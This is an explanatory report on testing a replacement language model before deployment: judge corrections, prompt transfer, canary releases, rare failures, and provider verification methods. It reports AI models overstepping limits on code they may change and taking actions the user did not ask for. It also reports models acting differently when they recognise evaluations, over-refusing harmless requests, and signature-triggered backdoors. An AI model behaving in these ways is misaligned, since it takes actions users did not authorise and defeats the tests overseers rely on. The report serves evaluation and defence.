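*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978 and also applies to medical screening tests. Suppose Verint's judge accepts 80 percent of the old model's answers and 78 percent of the new model's. The corrected rates are 80.2 and 76.4 percent, so the observed 2-point gap implies a true gap of about 3.8 points.

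The correction also widens the margin of error. If this judge had graded the 1,000 cases in the example above, the difference would be −1.9 points instead of −1.0, and the lower bound would fall from −2.7 to about −5.1, so the new model would fail a 3-point margin. Even that bound holds only if the deployer knows the judge's error rates exactly. Across Verint's interval for the false-positive rate, an observed gap of 2 points could mean a true gap of 2.8 to 6.1 points.

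More human grading reduces this uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. Estimating a single model's accuracy to within about 5 points then takes roughly 200 human-graded answers, however many the judge grades. They suggest starting with about ten correct and ten wrong answers, then grading more of whichever kind adds more to the uncertainty.

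Casey and colleagues used a different correction, which makes the gaps between models smaller. It assumes that each answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before the judge grades it, which pulls every model's estimated accuracy toward 50 percent. At the judge's average error rates, it would turn an observed gap of 2 points into about 1.2. The correction doesn't change which model comes out ahead, so Qwen3-32B's lead over Claude 3 Haiku is probably real. But it also shrinks losses, which makes a non-inferiority test too easy to pass. With the standard correction, a 5-point margin would have been much harder for Nova Lite and Gemma 3 to meet.

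Both corrections assume that the judge has the same error rates on both models' answers. Suppose both models are right 80 percent of the time, but the new model's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge accepts 57.5 percent of them, compared with 37.5 percent of the old model's. The new model's observed score would be 4 points higher, and the standard correction would increase this false gain to 7.5 points.

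*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a judge whose error rates on exam questions differed between models. Measured by true positive rate minus false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, the judge scored 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's biology answers but only 0.18 on Gemma 3's. On mathematics it scored 0.67 and 0.64. When error rates differ as much as they did in biology, a correction that uses the same rates for both models can favor the wrong model with high confidence, as happened in one of Fiedler's comparisons. A deployer therefore needs human grades for answers from both the old and the new model. Verint's 55 human-graded internal answers were spread across the full set of models, leaving too few from each to check whether the judge's error rates differed between them.

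The judge also has to stay the same throughout the comparison. Yu and colleagues found that a new version of a judge can reverse many of its predecessor's correct grades. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) compares decisions on 50 cases by Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, the provider's recommended replacement. The replacement reversed 19 of the decisions, and approvals fell from 23 to 6, although differences in how the researchers called the two models may explain part of this. A deployer whose judge is due for retirement should finish grading before then or regrade both models' answers with the new judge.

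### Testing the prompt with the model

A deployer that tries a new model with the old prompt may underestimate it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, took prompts written for GPT-4o and used them with three other models on programming problems. They then had GPT-5 adapt each prompt to the new model, using lessons from other tasks. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the easiest and hardest kinds of test:

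| Benchmark | Model | GPT-4o's prompt | Adapted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (basic) | o3 | 92.3 | 97.2 |
| | o4-mini | 96.5 | 98.4 |
| | Llama-3.1 70B | 68.7 | 79.9 |
| CodeContests (competition) | o3 | 48.6 | 56.4 |
| | o4-mini | 40.1 | 58.8 |
| | Llama-3.1 70B | 20.2 | 23.8 |

The prompt can affect which model scores best. On CodeContests, o3 led o4-mini by 8.5 points with the old prompt but trailed it by 2.4 with adapted prompts, though the second gap could be due to chance. Adaptation can also sharply lower a model's score. On HumanEval, a prompt from another automatic optimizer cut Llama's score from 68.7 to 36.0 percent.

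At Verint, by contrast, Casey and colleagues tried five rewritten prompts for Nova 2 Lite and concluded that their original prompt, developed for Claude 3 Haiku, worked "surprisingly well". The two rewrites that made the automatic tool reply "I don't know" more often raised estimated correctness on the internal set by 6.6 and 8.0 points, but neither helped on HotpotQA. Amazon's own prompt optimizer lowered HotpotQA results by an estimated 3.3 points.

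These findings are easier to reconcile if some parts of a prompt transfer better than others. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos et al., 2026) separates the task description from output format instructions and provider-specific conventions, and finds that the task description usually transfers and the rest needs adapting. Verint's migration fits this pattern, because Qwen3-32B could follow the old instructions but needed examples of the XML.

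Venkataraman and colleagues tested their method on extracting product details from 128,000 catalog entries. For text inputs, adapting the prompt raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by only 0.5 to 1.5 points over reusing it word for word. For the two Claude models, the adapted prompts tripled the cost per request, from 5.1 to 16.2 cents. A deployer would have to decide whether a gain of about half a point was worth the extra cost.

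A prompt heavily tuned for one model may be the least safe to reuse with another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved optimized prompts between models solving chess puzzles. Average accuracy improved in 31 of 49 pairings and fell in 16. The prompt that helped its own model most made five of the seven other models worse. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points on a test of whether one statement follows from another.

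A fair test therefore compares the old model, using its current prompt, with the new model, using the best prompt the deployer can find in the time available. Each candidate should get similar effort in prompt tuning. The deployer also has to keep the acceptance cases out of the tuning, since a prompt tuned until it passes those cases may do worse on new ones. A product with several prompts needs a test for each, as *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends.

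### Agents that inherit a history

An AI agent that works on a long project keeps a record of what it has done. When the deployer changes the model, the new model takes over that record, which can change how it behaves. Choi, Hwang and colleagues studied this in *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), using agents that shopped online, planned trips and searched the web over a series of linked sessions. They switched models about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The new model received everything its predecessor had written, including its reasoning.

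The new model tended to copy the old one's habits. Qwen3.5-27B normally mentions the budget and checks its work more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but after inheriting the small model's shopping history, it did both almost as rarely as the small model. When the small model inherited the large one's history, its success rate in the shopping task rose by about 35 percentage points. These effects were smaller but still present when the researchers compared only runs in which the two models had succeeded and failed at the same earlier sessions, so inheriting the results of better or worse work doesn't fully explain them.

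When a stronger model took over, summarizing the old history helped. Qwen3.5-27B's average success rate after taking over from the small model was 23.7 percent with the full history and 29.9 percent with a summary, which was still lower than when it did all the work itself. Removing only the old model's reasoning helped much less, raising the rate to 25.3 percent. When a weaker model took over, the full history worked better, with a success rate of 28.6 percent compared with 14.7 percent for a summary.

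A test that starts the new model with an empty history could overstate how well it will do on projects already under way. The study covers only a few open-weight models, because the full reasoning of the leading closed models isn't available. A model replacing one of those would receive less of its predecessor's reasoning, so the effect might be weaker.

Agents that store facts in a searchable memory need a separate check. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) describes one that doesn't require a judge. The researchers put random codes into invented histories, so the new model can answer questions about them only by using the memory. They also replace the embedding model, which turns text into the lists of numbers that the memory searches. The old and new embedding models produce lists of the same length, so a deployer could mix their output in one memory without getting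 an error message.

### Live traffic and the way back

A model can pass tests on saved cases and still fail on requests that nobody thought to include. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends two further stages before full release. In the first, *shadow traffic*, the deployer sends copies of live requests to the new model and records its answers, while customers see only the old model's. The deployer can then compare the two models' answers to the same current requests. This stage can't show how customers react to the new answers, and in a long conversation each follow-up question responds to something the old model wrote. If the model is an agent, the deployer also has to block the shadow copy's actions, because otherwise a customer might, for example, get the same refund twice.

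In the second stage, a *canary* release, the new model answers a small share of real requests. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests 10 percent, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests 5 to 10 percent for 24 to 48 hours, with an immediate return to the old version if results get worse. Whether two days is enough depends on traffic. Each request gets only one model's answer, so the deployer can no longer compare the two models' answers in pairs. If the old model is right 90 percent of the time, detecting a 1-point drop with 80 percent power takes about 6,000 graded answers from the new one. At Verint's volume of 5.3 million chats a month, a 5 percent canary would supply that many in a day. A service with 1,000 requests a day would have 100 after two days, enough to detect only a drop of about 8 points. It could run the canary longer, or use it mainly to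 catch obvious faults such as broken formatting and slow replies.

Going back to the old model is easiest if the deployer has saved its name along with the old prompt, settings and output-processing code, because the old model may not work properly with a prompt written for the new one. The deployer should also decide in advance what would trigger a return, such as a certain rate of unreadable replies. A return is possible only until the provider shuts the old model down. With 60 days' notice, as for Claude 3 Haiku, a team that spent seven weeks on testing would have 11 days left for a reversible trial. After the shutdown, a second candidate that has passed the same test can serve as the fallback.

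## What passing an evaluation suite leaves unproven

A deployer whose replacement model passes its acceptance test may conclude that the old and new models are interchangeable. To reach that conclusion, it also has to assume that:

1. the test had enough cases to reveal any failure that matters;
2. future requests will resemble the test cases;
3. models with equal scores on public benchmarks are equally capable;
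4. the model behaves the same way outside the test as in it;
5. the test measured everything the deployer cares about, including safety.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a new model handles 1,000 independent test cases without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^1000, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 0.003. In general, after n cases with no failures,

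upper 95% limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had.

The test found no failures, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. At Verint's volume of 5.3 million chats a month, that could mean anywhere from zero to 15,900 failures a month. To rule out more than ten failures a month, Verint would need to run about 1.6 million test cases without a failure.

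The limit is much looser for small groups of requests. If only 20 of the 1,000 cases concern refunds, the model could still fail on up to about 14 percent of refund requests. (The rule of three gives 15 percent, but it is less accurate for fewer than about 30 cases.)

Two models can pass the same test and still differ in reliability. If the old model fails once in 100,000 chats and the new one fails once in 1,000, the new model still has a 37 percent chance of completing a 1,000-case test without a failure. At Verint's volume of about 5.3 million chats a month, the new model would fail about 5,300 times a month, compared with 53 for the old one.

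*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests, and describes the result as a first approximation that assumes requests are independent. The average number of failures is the same without independence, but if failures cluster, the actual number is much harder to predict.

Failures often cluster on particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the names and numbers in nine school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. On one problem, 82 percent of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. On another, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often went wrong when a recipe used one cup of water, because it converted the cup into 16 teaspoons for no reason. A customer whose requests always contain such a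 value could get a wrong answer every time, while other customers see no problem.

Two of the models answered more than 99.9 percent of one problem's versions correctly, yet one failed 2.4 times as often as the other. Random sampling needs about 10 million answers to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. Kim and colleagues cut the number of requests by a factor of up to 156 by learning which values in a problem template cause failures and sampling those more often. However, their method needs a template with a known list of values, which an open-ended chat service doesn't have.

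In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. For each test request, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer, which may be above zero even if every observed answer was harmless. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. In their model, its negative logarithm shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in requests.

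Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.01 percent chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1 percent chance. The negative natural logarithm of the chance falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or to 0.75 of its earlier value. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in requests, the chance is about 0.6 percent for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 2 percent for the riskiest of 100,000.

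In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time. Each forecast depends on only the ten riskiest test requests, so an unusual sample can make it inaccurate. The method also assumes that future requests will be of the same kind as the test requests.

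### Requests and failures nobody foresaw

A test set can only cover the uses that people knew about when they wrote it. If a shop tests a model on summer traffic and then starts selling insurance in the winter, the test is weak evidence of how well the model will answer insurance questions.

Even a developer with enormous amounts of traffic has trouble recreating real use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company took real conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. It estimated from these replies, for instance, that about 0.056 percent of GPT-5.5's replies might violate its harassment policy, before any other safeguards. When OpenAI reran GPT-5.4 Thinking on the same kind of conversation, the violation rates differed from those in live use, even though the model was the same. The company warns that the estimates sometimes have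 significant biases.

A deployer can copy this check by running its old model on saved requests and comparing the results with that model's live record. A large gap means the test setup changes the results, perhaps because it leaves out documents or tools the model has in live use.

A test can also include the right request but miss the failure because it doesn't measure the relevant quality. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after traveling. The airline had no such policy, and nothing in its system checked the chatbot's claims against its policies. The paper also cites a deployment where accuracy stayed between 86 and 88 percent over five checks while the variety of the answers fell by a factor of 6.5. The model would have passed an accuracy test each time, though users who wanted varied suggestions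 would have been worse off.

Of 36 publicly documented incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53 percent were silent, meaning people found the problem only through a complaint, an audit or a manual review. That share isn't a reliable estimate for AI failures in general, because companies may fix obvious failures before they become public, and nobody can count the undiscovered silent ones.

### Equal scores on public benchmarks

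Public benchmarks contain more questions than most deployers can write, but the model's training data may include them. This overlap, called *contamination*, can raise a score without making the model better at new questions. A deployer with black-box access can't search the training data, but it can change the names and numbers in the questions and see whether the score falls. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading models' near-perfect scores on school mathematics fell after such changes. A fall is a warning sign but not proof of contamination, because the new numbers can also make the questions harder for the model.

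Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum, which researchers call *saturation*. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, judged 29 of 60 popular benchmarks to be saturated, with older ones more likely to be. They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with its standard error:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error
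saturation = exp(−R²)

The result is 1 if the two scores are equal and approaches zero as the gap grows.

The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends on how the researchers calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that the largest benchmarks don't dominate the results. If the best model scores 92 percent on 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90, the test is counted as having only 100 questions, and its saturation is 0.78, which counts as high. With all 10,000 questions counted, the saturation is almost zero, and a deployer could easily tell the two models apart. When the researchers tried the full counts, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five.

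Keeping test questions private is a common defense against contamination. Akhtar and colleagues found that doing so made little difference to saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence is weak.

Models that get the same questions right can still differ in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this with questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly. An AI judge compared pairs of correct solutions, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder questions. The squared error of these predictions was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as good as the average earlier one.

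A deployer could use this method to compare two models that both get full marks on its own test. The method would work less well for closed models that hide their reasoning. Without the reasoning, the squared error on science questions rose from 0.27 to 0.94. The method also failed to beat the simple average in four of ten comparisons across different periods in mathematics and science. In early 2025, it underestimated the first reasoning models.

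### Behavior that appears only with a trigger

Some behavior is practically impossible to find by testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly builds in a backdoor and sells loan applicants small changes, such as a slightly different loan amount, that guarantee approval.

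The backdoor uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check without the secret key. The company adds a check to the original model h:

f(x) = the company's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature
f(x) = h(x), otherwise

The company triggers the backdoor by hiding a signature in minor details of the application. A tester without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, so f and h give the same answer on every application the tester tries.

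Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the signature scheme is secure, an efficient program that can query both models has only a negligible chance of finding an input on which they differ. This rules out detection by any practical black-box test, including one that compares millions of answers. Seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help the tester create new ones.

The proof concerns classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels, but the same trick would work on a hosted language model. The provider could check each prompt for a signature before passing it to the model. Someone who could inspect the provider's software might notice the check.

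A second set of results covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The proofs apply to two simple kinds of model, not to modern language models. One kind is trained on random Fourier features, which transform the input with randomly chosen waves, and the other is a neural network with a single hidden layer of random units. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. Detecting the backdoor would then require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. For one kind of model, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and for the other it is finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network.

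*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on another method, in which the attacker adds examples of the trigger to the training data. If those examples are enough to teach the model to recognize the trigger, a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn to recognize it by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted this kind of reconstruction.

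That result is little help to most deployers because it assumes that the defender has the model's weights and already has examples of the trigger. It also doesn't apply when an attacker edits the weights directly.

Ordinary updates are not attacks, and providers have little reason to hide a signature check in a customer-service model. Most changes also leave traces on unrelated prompts, which is why Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of fine-tuning with the prompt "x". A change to an endpoint that was supposed to stay the same is therefore unlikely to be completely hidden unless someone is trying to hide it. The traces are less useful for a successor model, because it differs from the old one on almost every prompt and finding a difference doesn't help the deployer find a dangerous one.

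A model's behavior can also depend on a trigger that no attacker planted. For example, Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 affected only an estimated 0.03 percent of traffic. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now distinguish evaluations from real use and change their behavior. A provider that recognizes a customer's tests could also treat them differently.

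### Safety can change as capability rises

GPT-5.5 scored higher on average than GPT-5.4 on all three benchmarks that Xu and Wu used. OpenAI's safety tests gave mixed results for the same upgrade. GPT-5.5 was better at avoiding accidental damage to users' work. But when OpenAI had both models continue recorded coding sessions, GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often, though almost never seriously. It more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what code it could change, and acted when the user had only asked a question.

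Safety scores near 100 percent can hide large relative changes in the failure rate. The blogger thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.5 scored 96.3 percent on one of OpenAI's tests, down from 99.8 percent for the earlier version, so the failure rate rose about 18-fold, from 0.2 to 3.7 percent. A lower score doesn't always mean worse behavior, though. GPT-5.5's score for avoiding hateful content fell from 94.3 to 86.8 percent, but OpenAI traced this to requests to translate hateful text, and its rules allow such translations.

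Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested two generations of four model families with the same 726 prompts, which professional testers had written to provoke harmful answers. Half were text only, and half combined text with an image. People rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

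| Older model → newer model | All prompts | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19 → 27 | 30 → 26 | 9 → 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9 → 19 | 12 → 20 | 5 → 19 |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62 → 55 | 63 → 60 | 61 → 50 |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39 → 34 | 31 → 33 | 47 → 35 |

On these figures, a company that tested only text would have concluded that GPT-5 was slightly safer than GPT-4o and missed the threefold rise in successful attacks with images. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused fewer requests outright, which may explain part of their higher rates of successful attacks.

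The exact size of these changes is uncertain. Ford and colleagues report much lower rates for GPT-4o elsewhere in the paper, including 4.3 percent for text-only attacks. Using that figure would turn the apparent improvement on text into a large decline. The number of raters also dropped from 17 to 12 between the two rounds. Stricter raters alone can't explain the results, since the other two families' overall rates fell.

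*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 small open-weight models, three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks covering truthfulness, social bias and safety. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next, compared with the 2.2 points that chance alone would produce. Of the 40 changes, 19 were declines.

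The share of scores that declined is weak evidence by itself, because random variation would also make about half of them fall. Six of the 19 declines were smaller than 2.2 points. The large swings are better evidence. Qwen's accuracy on questions about social bias rose from 40.7 to 65.0 percent, then fell to 43.0 percent. Its truthfulness score fell from 51.3 to 24.7 percent in the latest generation.

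Some of these swings may come from the test itself. Fan and colleagues limited every answer to 64 tokens, even on prompts that called for reasoning first, which could have cut off models that write at length. In one of the safety tests, models judged whether a request should be refused, but the researchers didn't check whether the models would refuse it themselves. They conclude only that a deployer should measure these scores again for each new version, which seems right even if the true drift is smaller than 8 points.

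Other evidence suggests that safety behavior is fairly stable within a model family. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested whether 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests or complied with harmful ones. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, harmful compliance on a test about hate speech stayed below 0.12 percent, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.6 to 8.6 percent. The researchers consider this stable compared with the differences between families, but it still means two more refusals for every 100 harmless requests of that kind.

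Switching to a different model family can cause a much larger change. On another benchmark, Llama 3 8B refused 11.1 percent of harmless requests and complied with 0.3 percent of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3 percent of the harmless requests and complied with 29.7 percent of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated, so a deployer has to measure both.

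Average refusal rates can also hide uneven treatment of different groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3 percent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate. When one user wrote of being proud to be Jewish, the earlier Llama 3 8B refused to respond in case the answer seemed discriminatory. A company could miss this problem if its safety test contained only harmful requests.

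### Is black-box testing enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to see more than a model's answers. There are too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones might cause trouble. They also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks a dangerous request, for example, they can't tell what the model would have done without the filter. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

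With access to the weights, auditors can calculate which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, instead of searching by trial and error. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it normally doesn't show. Training data and internal test results can point them to likely weaknesses. Casper and colleagues say the developer needn't hand over a copy of the model, because auditors could run their tests through a secure interface.

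*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and emphasizes that it lets auditors query a system as often as they like, use the same methods on any kind of model, and observe how the actual system behaves. The paper overstates the case when it says the results are guaranteed to match behavior in practice, since a system may behave differently when tested or change afterwards. But even an auditor with full access would need to test the finished product, because weights alone don't show how a model will behave with a particular company's prompt, documents and filters.

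The two positions are compatible if the amount of access depends on what the deployer needs to establish. Black-box testing can be enough when a task has few possible inputs and mistakes have minor consequences. If a form allows only 100,000 combinations of answers, a deployer can test all of them, as Kim and colleagues did with their mathematics problems. It can repeat the test whenever the model changes.

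Limits on the model's output help too. Suppose a company uses a model to sort 100,000 emails a month into 12 departments, and its software rejects any answer that isn't a department's name. If the model makes no errors on 3,000 representative cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1 percent on the error rate, or 100 emails a month. If each misdirected email costs $2 of staff time, the errors would cost up to about $200 a month. Even a hidden trigger could only cause an email to go to the wrong department, where staff would probably notice.

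A narrow task can still be risky. The bank's model in Goldwasser and colleagues' example only approves or rejects loans, but one wrong approval could cost thousands of dollars, and dishonest applicants have a reason to look for the trigger. More test cases wouldn't solve that problem. The bank could limit its losses by having an employee review every approval above a certain amount.

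## Evidence that only the provider can supply

A provider controls the weights, the software and the hardware, so it can give a deployer evidence that outside testing cannot. This evidence ranges from a version number, which takes no effort to supply but which the deployer has to take on trust, to a cryptographic proof that a particular model computed a particular answer. All of it shows only what ran. Even a perfect proof that Qwen3-32B wrote Verint's answers would not show that it serves customers as well as Claude 3 Haiku did.

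### Names, logs and log probabilities

The easiest evidence to get is the provider's own account: the model name returned with each response, a public change log and a record of past requests. A deployer can check the returned name and compare the dates in the change log with the dates of its alarms. All of this proves only what the provider reported. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, logs are still the level of proof companies can get in production. Amazon's Bedrock doesn't record requests by default, so a deployer there has to switch logging on before it needs the evidence.

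Logprobs are harder to fake, because a provider generally has to run the real model to produce them. A deployer with its own copy of an open-weight model can compare its logprobs with the provider's, allowing for small differences caused by chips and software. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 logprobs per token, while Anthropic, Mistral and Bedrock returned none, according to Cai and colleagues. Without a trusted copy, a deployer can only compare logprobs with earlier ones, as in logprob tracking.

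### Tests that developers publish for hosts

The developer of an open-weight model can publish its own service's behavior as a reference. Moonshot AI does this for Kimi K2 with *K2 Vendor Verifier*. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the program sends a fixed set of conversations to another company's endpoint and compares the tool calls with those from Moonshot's service. One score measures whether the endpoint calls a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's service, and another measures how often its calls have a valid format.

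On 4,000 requests, Moonshot's standard endpoint made 1,286 tool calls and its faster one made 1,301, all correctly formatted. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that the results were "broken" when an engineer first ran the published weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites results in which some commercial hosts' tool calls were only 61 to 72 percent similar to the reference.

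Moonshot released a broader set of six tests with Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the odd scores users had reported to wrong sampling settings, so the first test checks whether the host enforces the right ones. Others cover images, tool calls, programming and a mathematics contest whose very long answers can reveal compression that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot plans to publish a leaderboard of hosts. Because the hosts know these tests, the results are better evidence that a host can run the model correctly than that it always does.

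### Replaying an answer from its seed

A server doesn't need true randomness to pick tokens. It can generate random-looking numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, and anyone with the same seed and software can generate them again. Karvonen and colleagues use this to check answers produced at any temperature. Many serving programs pick a token by adding noise to the model's scores:

chosen token = the token i with the largest z_i + T × g_i

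Here z_i is the token's score, T is the temperature and g_i is noise from a Gumbel distribution, generated from the seed. This picks each token with the probability P(i, T) given at the start. The method, Token-DiFR, then works as follows:

1. The deployer sends a prompt with a seed and receives an answer.
2. A trusted copy of the model reads the prompt and the whole answer in one pass, which gives the scores at every position. Reading text this way is often three to five times faster than generating it.
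3. The deployer regenerates the noise and finds the token that the trusted copy would have picked at each position.
4. It measures how far the host's token fell short. If the copy would have picked a and the host picked b, the gap is

   δ = (z_a + T × g_a) − (z_b + T × g_b)

5. It caps very large gaps, averages them over many tokens, and compares the result with the average from machines known to be honest.

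Suppose the copy's totals are 5.15 for "Queens" and 5.10 for "New York". If the host picks "New York", the gap is 0.05, which rounding could explain. If it picks a token with a total of 3.75, the gap is 1.40, which rounding rarely produces. One different token doesn't affect the rest of the comparison, because the copy reads the host's answer instead of writing its own. An honest host usually matches the copy on more than 98 percent of tokens.

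The table gives the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested:

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Four-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Intermediate results stored at eight bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

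One long answer is enough to detect four-bit weights, whereas equality tests need hundreds of answers. The small temperature change was hard to detect because the honest machines used different chips and configurations. When the trusted copy ran on the same setup as the host, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

The test's ability to detect compression depends heavily on which machines count as honest. On this model, an uncompressed copy on Hugging Face's software had an average gap of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the four-bit copy on vLLM, not counting tokens that the sampling filters should have excluded. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results, reasoning that users must decide which differences between serving programs to accept. A deployer that accepted the difference between Hugging Face's software and vLLM would find compression much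 harder to detect.

The method costs the provider almost nothing, but unless the temperature is zero, the provider has to accept a seed and disclose how it samples. In November 2025 the researchers replayed about 500,000 tokens from each of five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of an eight-bit copy, which is what it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their divergence.

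A dishonest host could pass such an audit by running the real model only for requests at temperature zero. The researchers also haven't tested the method on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

### Records of the computation

A provider can also send a record of the numbers inside the model, called *activations*. *TOPLOC* (2025) saves the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer and compresses them to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The deployer runs the answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares its activations with the record. In the paper's tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms.

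Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models failed to detect small changes such as quantization. TOPLOC's records contained enough information to detect four-bit weights, since a classifier trained on them did so from a few tokens. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, sends random combinations of the activations instead of the largest ones. It detected four-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999 and needed 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC.

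These records show that the model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A host could generate an answer with a small model and then run the large one over it to produce a valid record. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the financial motive, because the host still has to run the large model. But their own figures show that reading costs less than writing. If reading costs a quarter as much as writing, and the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one, the cheating host saves about 65 percent. Replaying the seed detects this, so the researchers recommend both checks.

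### What attested hardware signs

A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated area of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. When it starts, the hardware calculates a *hash* of the loaded software, a short value that changes if any part of the software changes. The chip signs the hash with a built-in key. A deployer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

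The signature covers the weights only if the signed software also checks a hash of the weights. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) describes one product that does this, Tinfoil Modelwrap. The deployer must also check that its encrypted connection ends inside the protected area. Otherwise the host could show the deployer a statement from one machine and send answers from another.

Protection slows the model slightly. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 chip with 64 simultaneous requests, protection lowered the output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or about 3 percent. With one request at a time, output fell by 15 percent. The deployer has to trust the chip maker, and Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its guarantee. The host could attempt such an attack because it has the chip in its own building.

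Attestation doesn't require the deployer to hold the weights. If a closed model's developer published a hash for each version, the deployer could confirm that the weights hadn't changed since its acceptance test. The deployer would still depend on the developer to say which hash belongs to which model.

### Cryptographic proofs

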